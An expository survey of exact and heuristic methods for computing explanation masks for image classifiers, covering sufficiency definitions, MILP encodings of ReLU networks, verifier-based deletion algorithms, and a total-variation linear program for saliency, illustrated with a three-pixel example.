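# Exact and heuristic ways of computing explanation masks for image classifiers

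## What an explanation mask is and what an exact one would be

An explanation mask marks the part of an image that accounts for a classifier's decision about it. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which output a class and a score but no reasons. A radiologist acting on that output, or an engineer looking for a fault, may want to know which pixels the decision depended on. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe in *RISE* how ResNet50, a standard image network, reported a cow in a photograph of several sheep. Their map of the important pixels attributed the "cow" score to the one black sheep, and they suspected that the training images included too few black sheep.

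There are dozens of ways to compute such a mask, or the pixel scores behind it. Some have a mathematical proof and others a good benchmark score, and authors use the word "exact" for more than one of these results.

### Classifier, mask and replacement rule

A classifier is a function that takes an image x, a list of d pixel values, and returns one score per class. Its decision, c(x), is the class with the highest score. Methods that prove things about classifiers mostly assume a ReLU network, which De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) define in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* as a chain of affine and ReLU layers. Affine layers compute weighted sums of their inputs plus constants, and ReLU layers replace every number v by max(0, v). Since a ReLU outputs either its input or zero, the network is piecewise linear, meaning that the space of images splits into regions and the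 scores are linear in the pixels within each region.

Three pixels are enough to show most of what follows. Let each range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the score be

score(x) = x3 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − 0.5

with the class "yes" when the score is positive and "no" otherwise. Pixel 3 has to be bright, and pixels 1 and 2 have to be bright enough between them. For the all-white image (1, 1, 1) the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so the score is 0.5 and the decision is "yes". The function has two linear pieces. Where x1 + x2 is at least 1 the score equals x3 − 0.5, and elsewhere it equals x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5.

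A binary mask specifies a set S of pixels to keep and hides the rest. A continuous mask gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1. The network needs a value at every pixel, so a replacement rule must specify what to put in place of hidden pixels. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the masked image as z⊙x + (1 − z)⊙x′, where x is the original image, x′ is the replacement image, z is the mask and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel, 0 replaces it, and 0.3 gives a blend with 30% of the original.

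The replacement rule alone can determine which pixels are enough for an explanation. In the three-pixel image, if black replaces the removed pixels, pixel 3 needs one of the other two to keep the "yes". If mid-grey (0.5) replaces them, pixel 3 is enough alone, because two grey pixels already add up to 1. White or a blur changes nothing, because the image is already uniformly white, so even the empty mask passes. In real photographs, masking can also add evidence that wasn't in the original image. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval region on a plain canvas may lead a classifier to report a balloon.

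An attribution map gives every pixel a score for how much it mattered, and thresholding the map produces a mask. The RISE map, for instance, gives each pixel the classifier's average score over random masks that keep that pixel. If each pixel of the small example stays or turns black with equal probability, the map is 0 for pixels 1 and 2 and 0.25 for pixel 3. A threshold of 0.1 leaves {3}, which does not keep the decision under black replacement. Thresholding a continuous mask can also change the decision. The mask (0.3, 0.3, 1) over a black background gives a score of 0.1, still a "yes", but a threshold of 0.5 again leaves only pixel 3 and lowers the score to −0.5.

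### Three kinds of sufficiency

A set of pixels is sufficient when keeping it preserves the decision. Write m(S, z) for the mixed image that has the pixels of x inside S and those of another image z everywhere else. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort the definitions in use into three, which come to this:

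- baseline sufficiency: c(m(S, b)) = c(x) for one fixed image b, such as an all-black one;
- probabilistic sufficiency: Pr[c(m(S, z)) = c(x)] ≥ δ, where z is random with a stated distribution and δ is a stated probability;
- robust sufficiency: c(m(S, z)) = c(x) for every z whose pixels all lie within ε of those of x, where ε is the perturbation radius.

Checking baseline sufficiency for a given set takes one run of the classifier. Checking probabilistic sufficiency takes an estimate from samples or an exact count. Robust sufficiency covers infinitely many images, so sampling cannot confirm it. That requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove the decision is constant over a range of inputs or find a counterexample. Given enough time, a complete verifier always does one or the other. Bassan, Eliav and Gur recommend robust sufficiency for safety-critical systems, where a single bad filling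 may matter, and baseline sufficiency where some replacement value has a natural meaning.

Probabilistic definitions also differ in how they fill the hidden pixels. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) draw them from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the kept pixels show. Bassan, Eliav and Gur condition on the kept pixels, which for a photograph would mean filling in surroundings that fit them. The two definitions agree when pixels are independent, which they are not in photographs.

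Here is the three-pixel example for all eight masks. The random column gives each hidden pixel the value 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Pixels kept | Score with hidden pixels black | Chance of "yes" with hidden pixels random |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1.5 | 3/8 |
| {1} | −0.5 | 1/2 |
| {2} | −0.5 | 1/2 |
| {3} | −0.5 | 3/4 |
| {1, 2} | −0.5 | 1/2 |
| {1, 3} | 0.5 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 0.5 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.5 | 1 |

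With black replacement, only {1, 3}, {2, 3} and the full image are sufficient. With random replacement, {3} keeps the decision in three of the four equally likely fillings of pixels 1 and 2, and fails only when both are black. It is therefore sufficient for δ = 0.7 but not for δ = 0.9.

In this example, the sets that pass the test with black replacement also pass with every other filling between 0 and 1, so they are robustly sufficient at ε = 1. This is because the example's score never falls when a pixel gets brighter, which makes black the worst case. In general, passing with one baseline is little evidence of passing with other fillings. The set {3}, for instance, passes with mid-grey but not with black. Robust sufficiency also depends on the radius, and {3} would pass at ε = 0.6.

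### Minimal, minimum and necessary sets

The full image is always sufficient but explains nothing, so people look for small sufficient sets. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any single pixel makes it insufficient. It is minimum if no sufficient set has fewer pixels. Logic-based papers call a sufficient set a weak abductive explanation, or a sufficient reason, and a minimal one an abductive explanation.

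In the example, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are both minimal under black replacement, and since they are equally small, both are also minimum. But a minimal set is not always minimum. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) gives a circuit with four inputs, all set to 1, whose minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Starting from all four inputs and dropping input 2 first leaves {1, 3, 4}, from which no other input can be dropped, even though {1, 2} is smaller.

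Under robust sufficiency, keeping an extra pixel only narrows the range of images to cover, so a sufficient mask stays sufficient when pixels are added. It follows that if no single pixel can be removed, no group can be removed either. The other two kinds of sufficiency lack this monotonicity. Suppose an image has two pixels, both white, and the classifier outputs "yes" when they are equal. With black replacement, hiding either pixel alone flips the decision, so {1, 2} is minimal in the sense that no single pixel can be removed. But hiding both restores the "yes", so the empty set is also sufficient. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty of probabilistic masks to this lack of monotonicity, and defines a minimal set by the stricter condition that no proper subset is sufficient.

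A necessary set, also called a contrastive explanation, is a minimal part of the input that is guaranteed to change the decision if altered in the right way (*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, 2022). In the three-pixel image, with all values from 0 to 1 permitted, the necessary sets are {3} and {1, 2}, because the decision can be changed by darkening pixel 3 or both of the others. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) gives a duality result that links necessary and sufficient sets. As Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva state it in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a pixel with every necessary set, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. Here a sufficient set must contain pixel 3 and at least one of pixels 1 and 2, so the minimal sufficient sets are again {1,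 3} and {2, 3}.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Most attribution maps come with no claim of sufficiency, and researchers usually compare them by two numbers that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced. For the insertion score, one starts from an image with everything hidden, reveals the pixels in order of claimed importance and records the classifier's score at each step. The area under this curve should be high. For the deletion score one starts from the full image and removes the most important pixels first, and a low area is better. If S(i) is the set of the i top-ranked pixels and f is the score of the class in question, then

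insertion = (1/d) · [f(m(S(1), b)) + … + f(m(S(d), b))]

and the deletion score is the same average with everything outside S(i) kept in place of S(i). Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred image as b for insertion and a constant value for deletion. Blur exposes fewer false edges as regions appear. It works badly for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

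Suppose a map ranks the example's pixels 3, 1, 2, and the replacement is always black. The insertion curve is −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, which averages 1/6, and the deletion curve is −0.5, −0.5, −1.5, which averages −5/6. The ranking 1, 3, 2 has the same insertion score but a worse deletion score, −1/2, because the decision doesn't change when pixel 1 is replaced. So even with a single replacement rule, two rankings can tie on insertion while one beats the other on deletion.

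*Beyond Output Faithfulness*, a 2025 paper on feature attribution, notes that a high insertion area shows the retained pixels to be sufficient only along the one trajectory the curve follows. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 2 to the power 50,176 binary masks, and the curve passes through at most 50,177 of them. The replacement rule matters here too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that, on breast MRI scans, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were consistently the two strongest methods on deletion, but which of them led depended on what replaced the removed regions.

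Papers also don't all define the deletion score the same way. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines the deletion curve by removing the least important pixels first. With this order and a shared replacement rule, the paper's two areas always add up to 1 and carry the same information.

### Three meanings of "exact"

An author who calls a mask exact may mean that it is the optimum of a stated objective. Macdonald and colleagues, for example, look for a mask that minimizes distortion plus λ times the mask's size. Distortion is the expected squared change in the score when the pixels outside the mask are random (their formula has an extra factor of one half), and λ sets the penalty for each pixel in the mask. In the three-pixel example, without the one half and with λ = 1/2, the set {3} has distortion 1/4 and a total of 3/4. The sets {1, 3} and {2,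 3} have no distortion and a total of 1, the empty set also has a total of 1, and no other set has a lower total. So {3} is the exact optimum, but it does not preserve the decision when pixels 1 and 2 both turn black, because the objective does not require the decision to hold in every case.

A method can have a precise objective and still not find its optimum. Macdonald and colleagues run gradient descent on a continuous version of their objective, which finds a stationary point, where small steps no longer improve it. Møller and colleagues optimise the insertion area directly, again by approximate gradients. They also show that the ranking with the best area gives the best mask of every size only if each of those best masks lies inside the next larger one.

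"Exact" may instead mean a proof that a given mask is sufficient, usually in the robust sense. The mask {1, 3} is sufficient because, with x1 = 1, the ReLU receives −x2, which is never positive, so it outputs 0 and the score stays at 0.5 whatever the value of pixel 2. Such a proof doesn't show that the mask is small, since the full image can also be proved sufficient. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) proves sufficiency from bounds that enclose the network's true outputs with some slack. Its masks are sufficient for the real network, but because of the slack they may include pixels that could be removed without losing sufficiency.

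Time limits have a similar effect. De Palma and colleagues give an example using a small network with nine inputs, trained on breast cancer data. The standard procedure produces a mask of inputs 6, 7 and 9. The verifier had found a counterexample for input 6, but inputs 7 and 9 were included only because it had run out of time, so they may have been irrelevant.

The most demanding meaning of "exact" is a proof that no smaller mask is sufficient, and this also comes in two strengths. Under robust sufficiency, a set is proven minimal if dropping each pixel in turn always yields a counterexample. To prove that it is minimum, one must rule out every smaller set, including those that share no pixel with it. In the example, the necessary sets {3} and {1, 2} have no pixel in common, so any sufficient set needs at least two pixels, and {1, 3} has two. This shortcut is not available for large networks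 in general. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding the smallest set can take a number of verifier calls exponential in the number of inputs, and that existing methods for general networks find only minimal sets.

Researchers compute masks with these aims in three ways. The first encodes the network as a system of logical or arithmetic constraints and uses a solver or verifier to prove that a mask is sufficient and, where possible, minimal or minimum. The second relaxes part of the problem, either the keep-or-hide choice or the description of the network, into a linear or convex program that can be solved quickly, but it gives only a bound or an approximate mask. The third uses masking heuristics, which hide parts of the image, track the score and keep the parts that seem to matter. These heuristics often require only the ability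 to run the classifier.

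## The case for exact masks: solvers and proofs

A mask usually comes with the claim that its pixels are enough for the classifier's decision. Researchers in formal explainability, a field that dates from about 2018, hold that anyone who makes this claim should prove it, especially where errors have serious consequences. Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev came to the field from work on logic solvers, while Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and Caterina Urban came from the verification of software and neural networks. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) lists the field's standards as a rigorous definition of an explanation, a rigorous way of computing it, and a certificate for the result.

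*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) illustrates the danger with a skin-diagnosis model. Suppose its explanation includes only the lesions, yet patients with similar lesions and different skin tones receive different diagnoses. The explanation is false, and it hides a bias from the dermatologist who relies on it. A heuristic can return such a mask because it tries only a finite number of altered images. A sound verifier would not certify it, provided that the permitted changes include the change of skin tone.

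In a real example from the same paper, Anchors, a heuristic that looks for image segments nearly sufficient for the decision, returned a mask for a "keep right" traffic sign. When the background around the masked part was changed, the classifier reported "yield" with 99.92% confidence. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) says the output of the most popular methods is often logically unsound and warns of catastrophic consequences if people rely on it in high-risk settings.

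A second argument for exact masks is that they are easier to trust, because a person can check a rigorous explanation without relying on the program that produced it (*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, 2022). In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) suggest running a solver on heuristic masks as well, to validate them and remove unnecessary pixels.

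Proofs also reveal pixels that people would leave out of a mask. In a handwritten "2" from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, most people would mark the white stroke. The mask from VeriX, a tool by Wu and colleagues, also includes parts of the black background, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". A mask of the stroke alone would miss that the classifier depends on those parts of the background being black.

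Advocates of exact masks concede that proofs are slow and that the resulting masks are often unwieldy. The guarantee also covers only the classifier's behavior, so VeriX explains a wrong decision in the same way as a right one. This is what an engineer looking for a fault needs, but it doesn't tell a doctor whether the diagnosis is correct.

### A ReLU as linear constraints

A trained network is a fixed set of numbers, and its weighted sums are already linear. Only the ReLUs need special treatment. Let z be the number entering a ReLU and y the number leaving it, and suppose that z always lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u. With one binary variable a, which is 0 or 1, four linear constraints describe the unit exactly:

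y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this forces y = z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. In each case, the other upper bound on y has no effect because z stays between l and u. The variable a therefore records whether the ReLU is on or off.

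In the three-pixel example, z = 1 − x1 − x2. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so z ranges from −1 to 1. This gives l = −1 and u = 1, and the constraints are y ≥ 0, y ≥ 1 − x1 − x2, y ≤ a and y ≤ 2 − x1 − x2 − a. The score is x3 − y − 0.5. A full network needs four constraints of the same form for every ReLU, linked through the weighted sums. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, needs no encoding because it never changes which class has the highest score.

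Propagating the pixel ranges through the weights gives the bounds l and u. If they show that z can never be negative, or never positive, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no binary variable. Otherwise, tight bounds still make solving faster, because solvers begin by allowing a to be a fraction. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the example's ReLU outputs 0, but with a = 1/2 the constraints permit any y up to 1/2. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows that the four constraints are as tight as possible when z is a single variable, but not when it is a sum of several inputs, as it is in a network. Adding inequalities for that case sped up the paper's verification runs on digit classifiers by orders of magnitude.

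Ignatiev and colleagues used a variant that needs no bounds. They wrote z as y − s, where y and s are non-negative and a binary variable forces one of them to be zero.

### The smallest mask for one replacement

With a fixed replacement value for every pixel, a single run of a MILP solver finds the minimum mask. Let m_i be 1 if the mask keeps pixel i and 0 if it hides it. If x_i is the pixel's original value and b_i its replacement, the network receives

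b_i + m_i(x_i − b_i)

This is linear in m_i, because x_i and b_i are known numbers. These expressions become the input to the encoded network. The solver then minimises the sum of the m_i, subject to the original class's score exceeding every other score by at least a small amount τ. The constraint needs τ because solvers can handle "at least" but not "more than".

With black replacement, the input for each pixel of the example is simply m_i, and the whole problem fits on a few lines:

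minimise m1 + m2 + m3 subject to

m3 − y − 0.5 ≥ τ

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ 1 − m1 − m2,  y ≤ a,  y ≤ 2 − m1 − m2 − a

with m1, m2, m3 and a each 0 or 1.

The first constraint can hold only if m3 = 1 and y is below 0.5. Since y is at least 1 − m1 − m2, at least one of m1 and m2 must also be 1. The optimum is therefore 2, and the solver returns {1, 3} or {2, 3}. With mid-grey replacement, the optimum of the same program is 1, and the solver returns {3}. For masks made of regions, the program has one variable per region instead of one per pixel.

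A solver that stops early is still useful because it returns the best mask it has found and a lower bound on the size of any sufficient mask, which together show how much larger than the minimum the mask could be. However, these results hold for only one replacement image.

### Every replacement at once

Robust sufficiency is harder to encode because it requires that there is a mask for which the decision stays the same under all permitted replacements. A MILP solver can handle "there is" but not "for all", because it looks for a single assignment of values to all its variables. If the mask and the replacements were variables of one program, the solver would only have to find one set of replacements that preserves the decision. For the three-pixel image, it would hide every pixel, fill all three with white, and return the empty mask.

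To avoid this problem, one fixes the mask, meaning the set of kept pixels, and uses the solver to search for a filling of the other pixels, within the permitted range, that changes the decision. This is again a "there is" question, the same one that a verifier solves. An outer loop then selects the next mask to test.

The simplest outer loop is the deletion algorithm. Ignatiev and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018, allowing pixels to take any value, and VeriX uses it with changes of at most ε. The algorithm starts by keeping every pixel, then goes through them in some order. At each step, it lets the current pixel vary together with all those already dropped. If the verifier proves that the decision cannot change, the algorithm drops the pixel. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the pixel stays fixed at its original value for the rest of the run.

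The table traces two orders on the three-pixel image, with values from 0 to 1 permitted.

| Order | Pixel tested | Pixels free to vary | Result of the query | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | Proof: the score stays 0.5 | drop 1 |
| | 2 | 1, 2 | Counterexample (0, 0, 1), score −0.5 | keep 2 |
| | 3 | 1, 3 | Counterexample (1, 1, 0), score −0.5 | keep 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 2 | Proof: the score stays 0.5 | drop 2 |
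| | 1 | 1, 2 | Counterexample (0, 0, 1), score −0.5 | keep 1 |
| | 3 | 2, 3 | Counterexample (1, 1, 0), score −0.5 | keep 3 |

The first order returns {2, 3} and the second returns {1, 3}. Both answers are correct, and the order alone decides between them.

One pass over the pixels is enough. In the first order, pixel 2 stays because changing only pixels 1 and 2 can produce the image (0, 0, 1), which changes the decision. Dropping more pixels can only widen the range of permitted images, so this counterexample remains valid at the end. On this basis, Wu and colleagues prove that the returned mask is sufficient if the verifier never certifies a false statement, and minimal if the verifier also settles every query. The method makes one query per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST digit.

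The procedure also produces a counterexample for each pixel it keeps, without extra computation. For a handwritten "1", VeriX can show which pixels rule out an "8", which rule out a "5" and which rule out a "2". A counterexample proves only that one alteration changes the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues, in their 2026 work on counterfactuals, turn it into a guarantee by applying the same procedure to the counterexample. For example, the small classifier labels (0, 0, 1) "no". The minimal sufficient set for this input is {1, 2}, so making those two pixels black guarantees a "no" whatever the value of pixel 3.

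The deletion algorithm is not guaranteed to find the smallest mask. The 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues gives a different algorithm that is, based on the fact that every sufficient set shares a pixel with every necessary set. The algorithm keeps a list of pixel groups that any sufficient mask must overlap. In each round, it computes the smallest mask that overlaps every group on the list, and the solver checks whether that mask is sufficient. If the solver finds a counterexample, the hidden pixels whose values changed in it become a new group on the list. The search ends when the solver proves that the mask is sufficient, because any smaller mask would miss at least one group.

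On the three-pixel image the list starts empty, so the loop first tests the empty mask. Suppose the solver returns (1, 1, 0), which changes only pixel 3. The first group is then {3}, and the next candidate is the mask {3}. Every counterexample to this mask must darken both other pixels, which adds the group {1, 2}. The next candidate is {1, 3} or {2, 3}, and the solver proves it sufficient. These three queries also establish that no one-pixel mask is sufficient. If the first counterexample is less informative, such as (0, 0, 0), it gives only the group {1, 2, 3}, and the loop needs more rounds. In the 2018 experiments, no computation of a minimum mask for an MNIST digit finished within an hour.

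### Branch and bound inside the verifier

Both loops treat the verifier as a black box, although it takes up nearly all the running time. The verifier must determine whether the margin, the original class's score minus that of its strongest rival, stays positive for every permitted filling. It first computes a lower bound on the margin, usually from linear approximations of the ReLUs. A positive bound completes the proof, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true margin may still be positive if the approximation is too loose.

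A classifier with a single pixel p is enough to show what happens next. Let its score be 0.75 − p + ReLU(2p − 1), with "yes" when the score is positive, and let p range from 0 to 1. Bounding each term separately gives at least −1 for −p and at least 0 for the ReLU, so the score is at least −0.25. This bound is inconclusive. The verifier now splits the problem according to the state of the ReLU:

- If 2p − 1 is negative, the ReLU outputs 0 and p is below 0.5, so the score 0.75 − p is above 0.25.
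- If 2p − 1 is zero or more, the ReLU passes its input on, and the score becomes p − 0.25. Since p is at least 0.5, this is at least 0.25.

Both cases are positive, which completes the proof. In a real network, the bound may still be negative after one split, so the verifier splits another ReLU within that case. The splits form a tree, and the verifier discards a branch as soon as its bound turns positive. With k undecided ReLUs there are up to 2 to the power k cases, so the method is complete but often too slow in practice. A MILP solver follows the same procedure when it fixes the binary variable a to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other.

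The verifier also searches for counterexamples while it bounds and splits, because one bad filling ends the query. The verifier that De Palma and colleagues use for FaVeX, the fastest of the tools here, runs an attack of ten gradient steps before any splitting. It then splits the ReLU that it estimates loosens the bound most, and works on up to 2,000 subproblems in parallel on a graphics card.

### Choosing the order of pixels

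The order determines which minimal mask the algorithm finds, so much of the later work concerns where to start. In their 2018 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3, and ran the deletion algorithm from the top left corner to the bottom right. It dropped the top of the image and kept the bottom. They admit that this result is logically correct but gives a reader little idea why the image got its label. Starting with pixels far from the centre, or with dark ones, gave different but equally valid masks for the same image.

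VeriX instead uses the network to order the pixels. It changes each pixel on its own, by setting it to zero or inverting its brightness, and records how much the score of the predicted class falls. It puts pixels with little effect first, to free as many harmless pixels as possible before the margin runs out. On MNIST, this cut the average mask from 294 pixels under random orders to 181.

One weakness of this ranking is that it tests a deletion or an inversion, while the proof concerns changes of up to ε. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) corrects this in a successor called VeriX+, which computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score when each pixel alone varies by ε. The pixels with the highest bounds come first in the ranking. FaVeX ranks by the margin over the strongest rival class, because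 the verifier has to keep that margin positive. The reasoning is sound, but the gain is uneven. In the FaVeX paper's own tests, its order gave smaller masks on traffic signs and colour photographs, while the VeriX+ order often did better on digits. These rankings are still heuristics. They affect which mask the algorithm finds and how large it is, but a poor ranking can't make an insufficient mask pass verification.

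### Fewer and cheaper queries

Many pixels in an image are irrelevant, and testing them one at a time is slow. VeriX+ instead tests half of the remaining pixels as one batch. If the verifier proves that the whole batch can vary, the algorithm drops all of those pixels after a single query. Otherwise, it halves the batch and tries again. For eight pixels, this takes two queries if all are irrelevant and eleven if all are needed, while the one-by-one loop always takes eight. Both methods process the pixels in the same order, so they produce the same mask if the verifier is complete.

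VeriX+ also saves work within each query. To prove that a decision among ten classes holds, the verifier must rule out the other nine. Wu and colleagues check the classes with the highest scores on the original image first, because a failure usually involves one of them. A query that fails therefore often ends after one check. As an alternative to halving, they adapt QuickXplain, an older divide-and-conquer algorithm that tends to find smaller masks but takes longer.

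Halving helps only where irrelevant pixels come in long runs. Such runs are rare after the search has narrowed to a single pixel and the verifier fails to prove it irrelevant, so FaVeX then returns to testing one pixel at a time. It also gives batch queries only a tenth of the normal time limit.

Another way to reduce the computation is to shrink the network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave alike over the inputs in question. The smaller network outputs an interval for each class instead of a number, and the interval always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, the mask is sufficient for the smaller network, and hence for the original one.

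A counterexample found on the small network may be an artifact of the merging, so the algorithm runs it through the original network. If the original network's decision also changes, the pixel stays in the mask. If not, the algorithm refines the small network by splitting some of the merged neurons and repeats the query, continuing up to the full network if necessary.

Bassan and colleagues give an example with three inputs and two classes, in which class 2 scores 46 and class 1 scores 15. With inputs 2 and 3 fixed and input 1 free, the original network's scores range from 15 to 22 for class 1 and from 46 to 55 for class 2. Merging three neurons into one widens the ranges to 12–28 and 31–59. They still don't overlap, so the smaller network is enough to prove that the mask is sufficient. With only input 3 fixed, the merged network's ranges are 4–28 and 17–59, which overlap. Splitting off one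 neuron narrows them to 8–22 and 37–55, which no longer overlap, so the one-input mask is also sufficient.

For a given order of pixels, this procedure ends with the same mask as plain deletion. It is faster because small networks are enough to decide most of the pixels. If the user stops it early, the current mask is already sufficient, but larger than necessary.

Successive queries in FaVeX usually differ by one pixel, so it starts each query from the cases at which the last branch-and-bound tree ended. In the nine-input network trained on breast cancer data, one query frees inputs 1 to 5 and 8, and the verifier splits two ReLUs, which leaves three cases. The next query also frees input 9 and starts from those three cases instead of an empty tree. This reuse made the tests considerably faster on small networks, but not on the larger convolutional ones, which have so many ReLUs that a split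 useful for one query seldom helps the next.

The same idea helps the search for counterexamples even more. An ordinary search varies all the free pixels at once. FaVeX instead starts from the image that came closest to changing the decision in the previous search and varies only the newly freed pixel. This covers a small but promising part of the permitted images, and the ordinary methods remain available if it finds no counterexample.

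### Pixels that no query settles

The minimality theorem assumes a verifier that settles every query, but on large networks some queries time out. The traditional loop then keeps the pixel in the mask, as it did with inputs 7 and 9 of the breast cancer network. Using a fast verifier that only computes bounds and never splits also enlarges the mask. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues got masks averaging 331 pixels with such a verifier and 181 with a complete one.

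FaVeX, by De Palma and colleagues, instead sorts the pixels into three groups: invariants, which the verifier has proved can vary together without changing the decision; counterfactuals, for which it has found a changed decision; and unknowns, for which it ran out of time. The counterfactuals and unknowns together form the mask. The important change is that FaVeX lets unknown pixels vary in all later queries, whereas the traditional loop fixes them at their original values. This enlarges the range of images and makes counterexamples easier to find.

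In the nine-input network, for example, FaVeX marks input 7 as unknown and lets it vary. It then finds counterexamples for input 9 and for input 8, which the traditional loop had dropped as irrelevant. The mask grows from {6, 7, 9} to {6, 7, 8, 9}, with only input 7 unresolved.

De Palma and colleagues regard this larger mask as more informative because it separates inputs that are shown to matter from inputs that only might. This helps a reader whose image has several hundred kept pixels. But the label "counterfactual" means only that the decision changes when the pixel moves together with the invariants and the unknowns. Input 8 received the label only because input 7 was free to move, and a smaller sufficient mask without input 8 exists. With a complete verifier there are no unknowns, and the definition reduces to the ordinary minimal mask.

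### Other properties a solver can prove

A user may not need a proof that rules out every rival class. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a traffic sign whose nearest competing class is "no passing", a low-risk mistake, while confusing it with "60 kph" would be dangerous. Masks that guard against all classes tend to reflect the nearest one. The paper's method instead takes one dangerous class, finds the features most sensitive with respect to it, and proves that changing them by up to ε cannot produce that class. The solver then has only one rival to exclude, but the user must choose that class in advance, and the proof does not cover the others.

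A more radical approach is to stop fixing pixels one by one. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, object that deletion needs too many queries and depends too heavily on the order. A mask also cannot express relations between pixels. They use a general-purpose logic solver and fix selected ReLUs to be on or off, as they are for the image being explained. They then derive a condition on the image from the solver's proof that no other class is possible.

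In the three-pixel example, the only ReLU is off for the white image. Keeping it off requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and the score is then x3 − 0.5. The explanation becomes "pixels 1 and 2 add up to at least 1, and pixel 3 is above 0.5". Neither {1, 3} nor {2, 3} shows this relation, since each must fix one of the two interchangeable pixels at its original value. For real images, such conditions are long formulas over many pixels, and Kolárik and colleagues rely on separate visualisation methods to make them readable.

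## The case for linear and convex programs over the mask

Computing a mask that is proven sufficient for one handwritten digit can take hundreds of verifier queries, and on larger networks some queries never finish. Researchers in statistics and continuous optimisation instead replace the question of which pixels are sufficient with one that standard algorithms can answer quickly, and they state exactly what the answer measures. The resulting map is not proven sufficient, but the method runs on networks far too large for a complete verifier, and a user can ask how close the map comes to its stated target.

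Most heuristics lack the second advantage, a stated target. Luo, Barut and Jin (2021) object in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation* that the makers of popular attribution maps rarely say what quantity the maps estimate. Without a target, nobody can tell whether more computation improves a map.

### A linear program for local importance

The target that Luo and colleagues choose is the linearly estimated gradient (LEG). Take an image x, add random noise z with mean zero, and watch how the score f changes. The LEG is the list g of one number per pixel that best predicts the change by a weighted sum of the noise, meaning that it minimises

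E[(f(x + z) − f(x) − g·z)²]

If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together, the minimiser has a closed form:

γ = Σ⁻¹ E[(f(x + z) − f(x)) z]

The ordinary gradient describes only tiny changes to an image and can differ sharply between nearly identical images. The LEG covers a neighbourhood of the image, and the noise determines its size. For Gaussian noise, the LEG equals the average gradient over the noisy images. SmoothGrad, an older method, computes that average directly, and Sarpong and Commey point out that it is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier. Unlike SmoothGrad, the LEG needs only the network's scores, not access to its gradients.

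In the three-pixel example, the ReLU is off at the white image, so the gradient there is (0, 0, 1). Weak noise almost never turns the ReLU on, so the LEG is also (0, 0, 1). With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the ReLU is on in 24% of the noisy images, and the LEG is (0.24, 0.24, 1).

To estimate the LEG, one runs the classifier on n noisy images and replaces the expectation by an average. Call the average of (f(x + z) − f(x)) z over the samples v. Solving Σg = v gives an estimate that converges slowly, because there are as many unknowns as pixels. Luo and colleagues therefore add an assumption, that importance comes in contiguous regions, and solve

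minimise ‖Dg‖₁ subject to ‖(D⁺)ᵀ(v − Σg)‖∞ ≤ L

The matrix D takes the difference between each pair of neighbouring pixels, so the objective is the sum of all jumps in the map, known as its total variation. The vector v − Σg is the mismatch between a candidate map g and the samples. The pseudo-inverse D⁺ puts this mismatch on the scale of jumps, and L is the largest mismatch allowed on that scale. The program returns the permitted map with the least total variation. If L is big enough to cover the sampling noise, the true LEG is very probably among the permitted maps. Luo and colleagues call this estimator LEG-TV.

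Absolute values are not linear, but a standard trick removes them. Each jump gets an extra variable that must be at least the jump and at least its negative, and the program minimises the sum of these variables. Each bound on the mismatch becomes two linear inequalities. A grid of 28 by 28 pixels has 1,512 neighbouring pairs, so the program has 2,296 variables and 6,048 inequalities. Luo and colleagues solved problems of this size in under three seconds on an eight-core PC.

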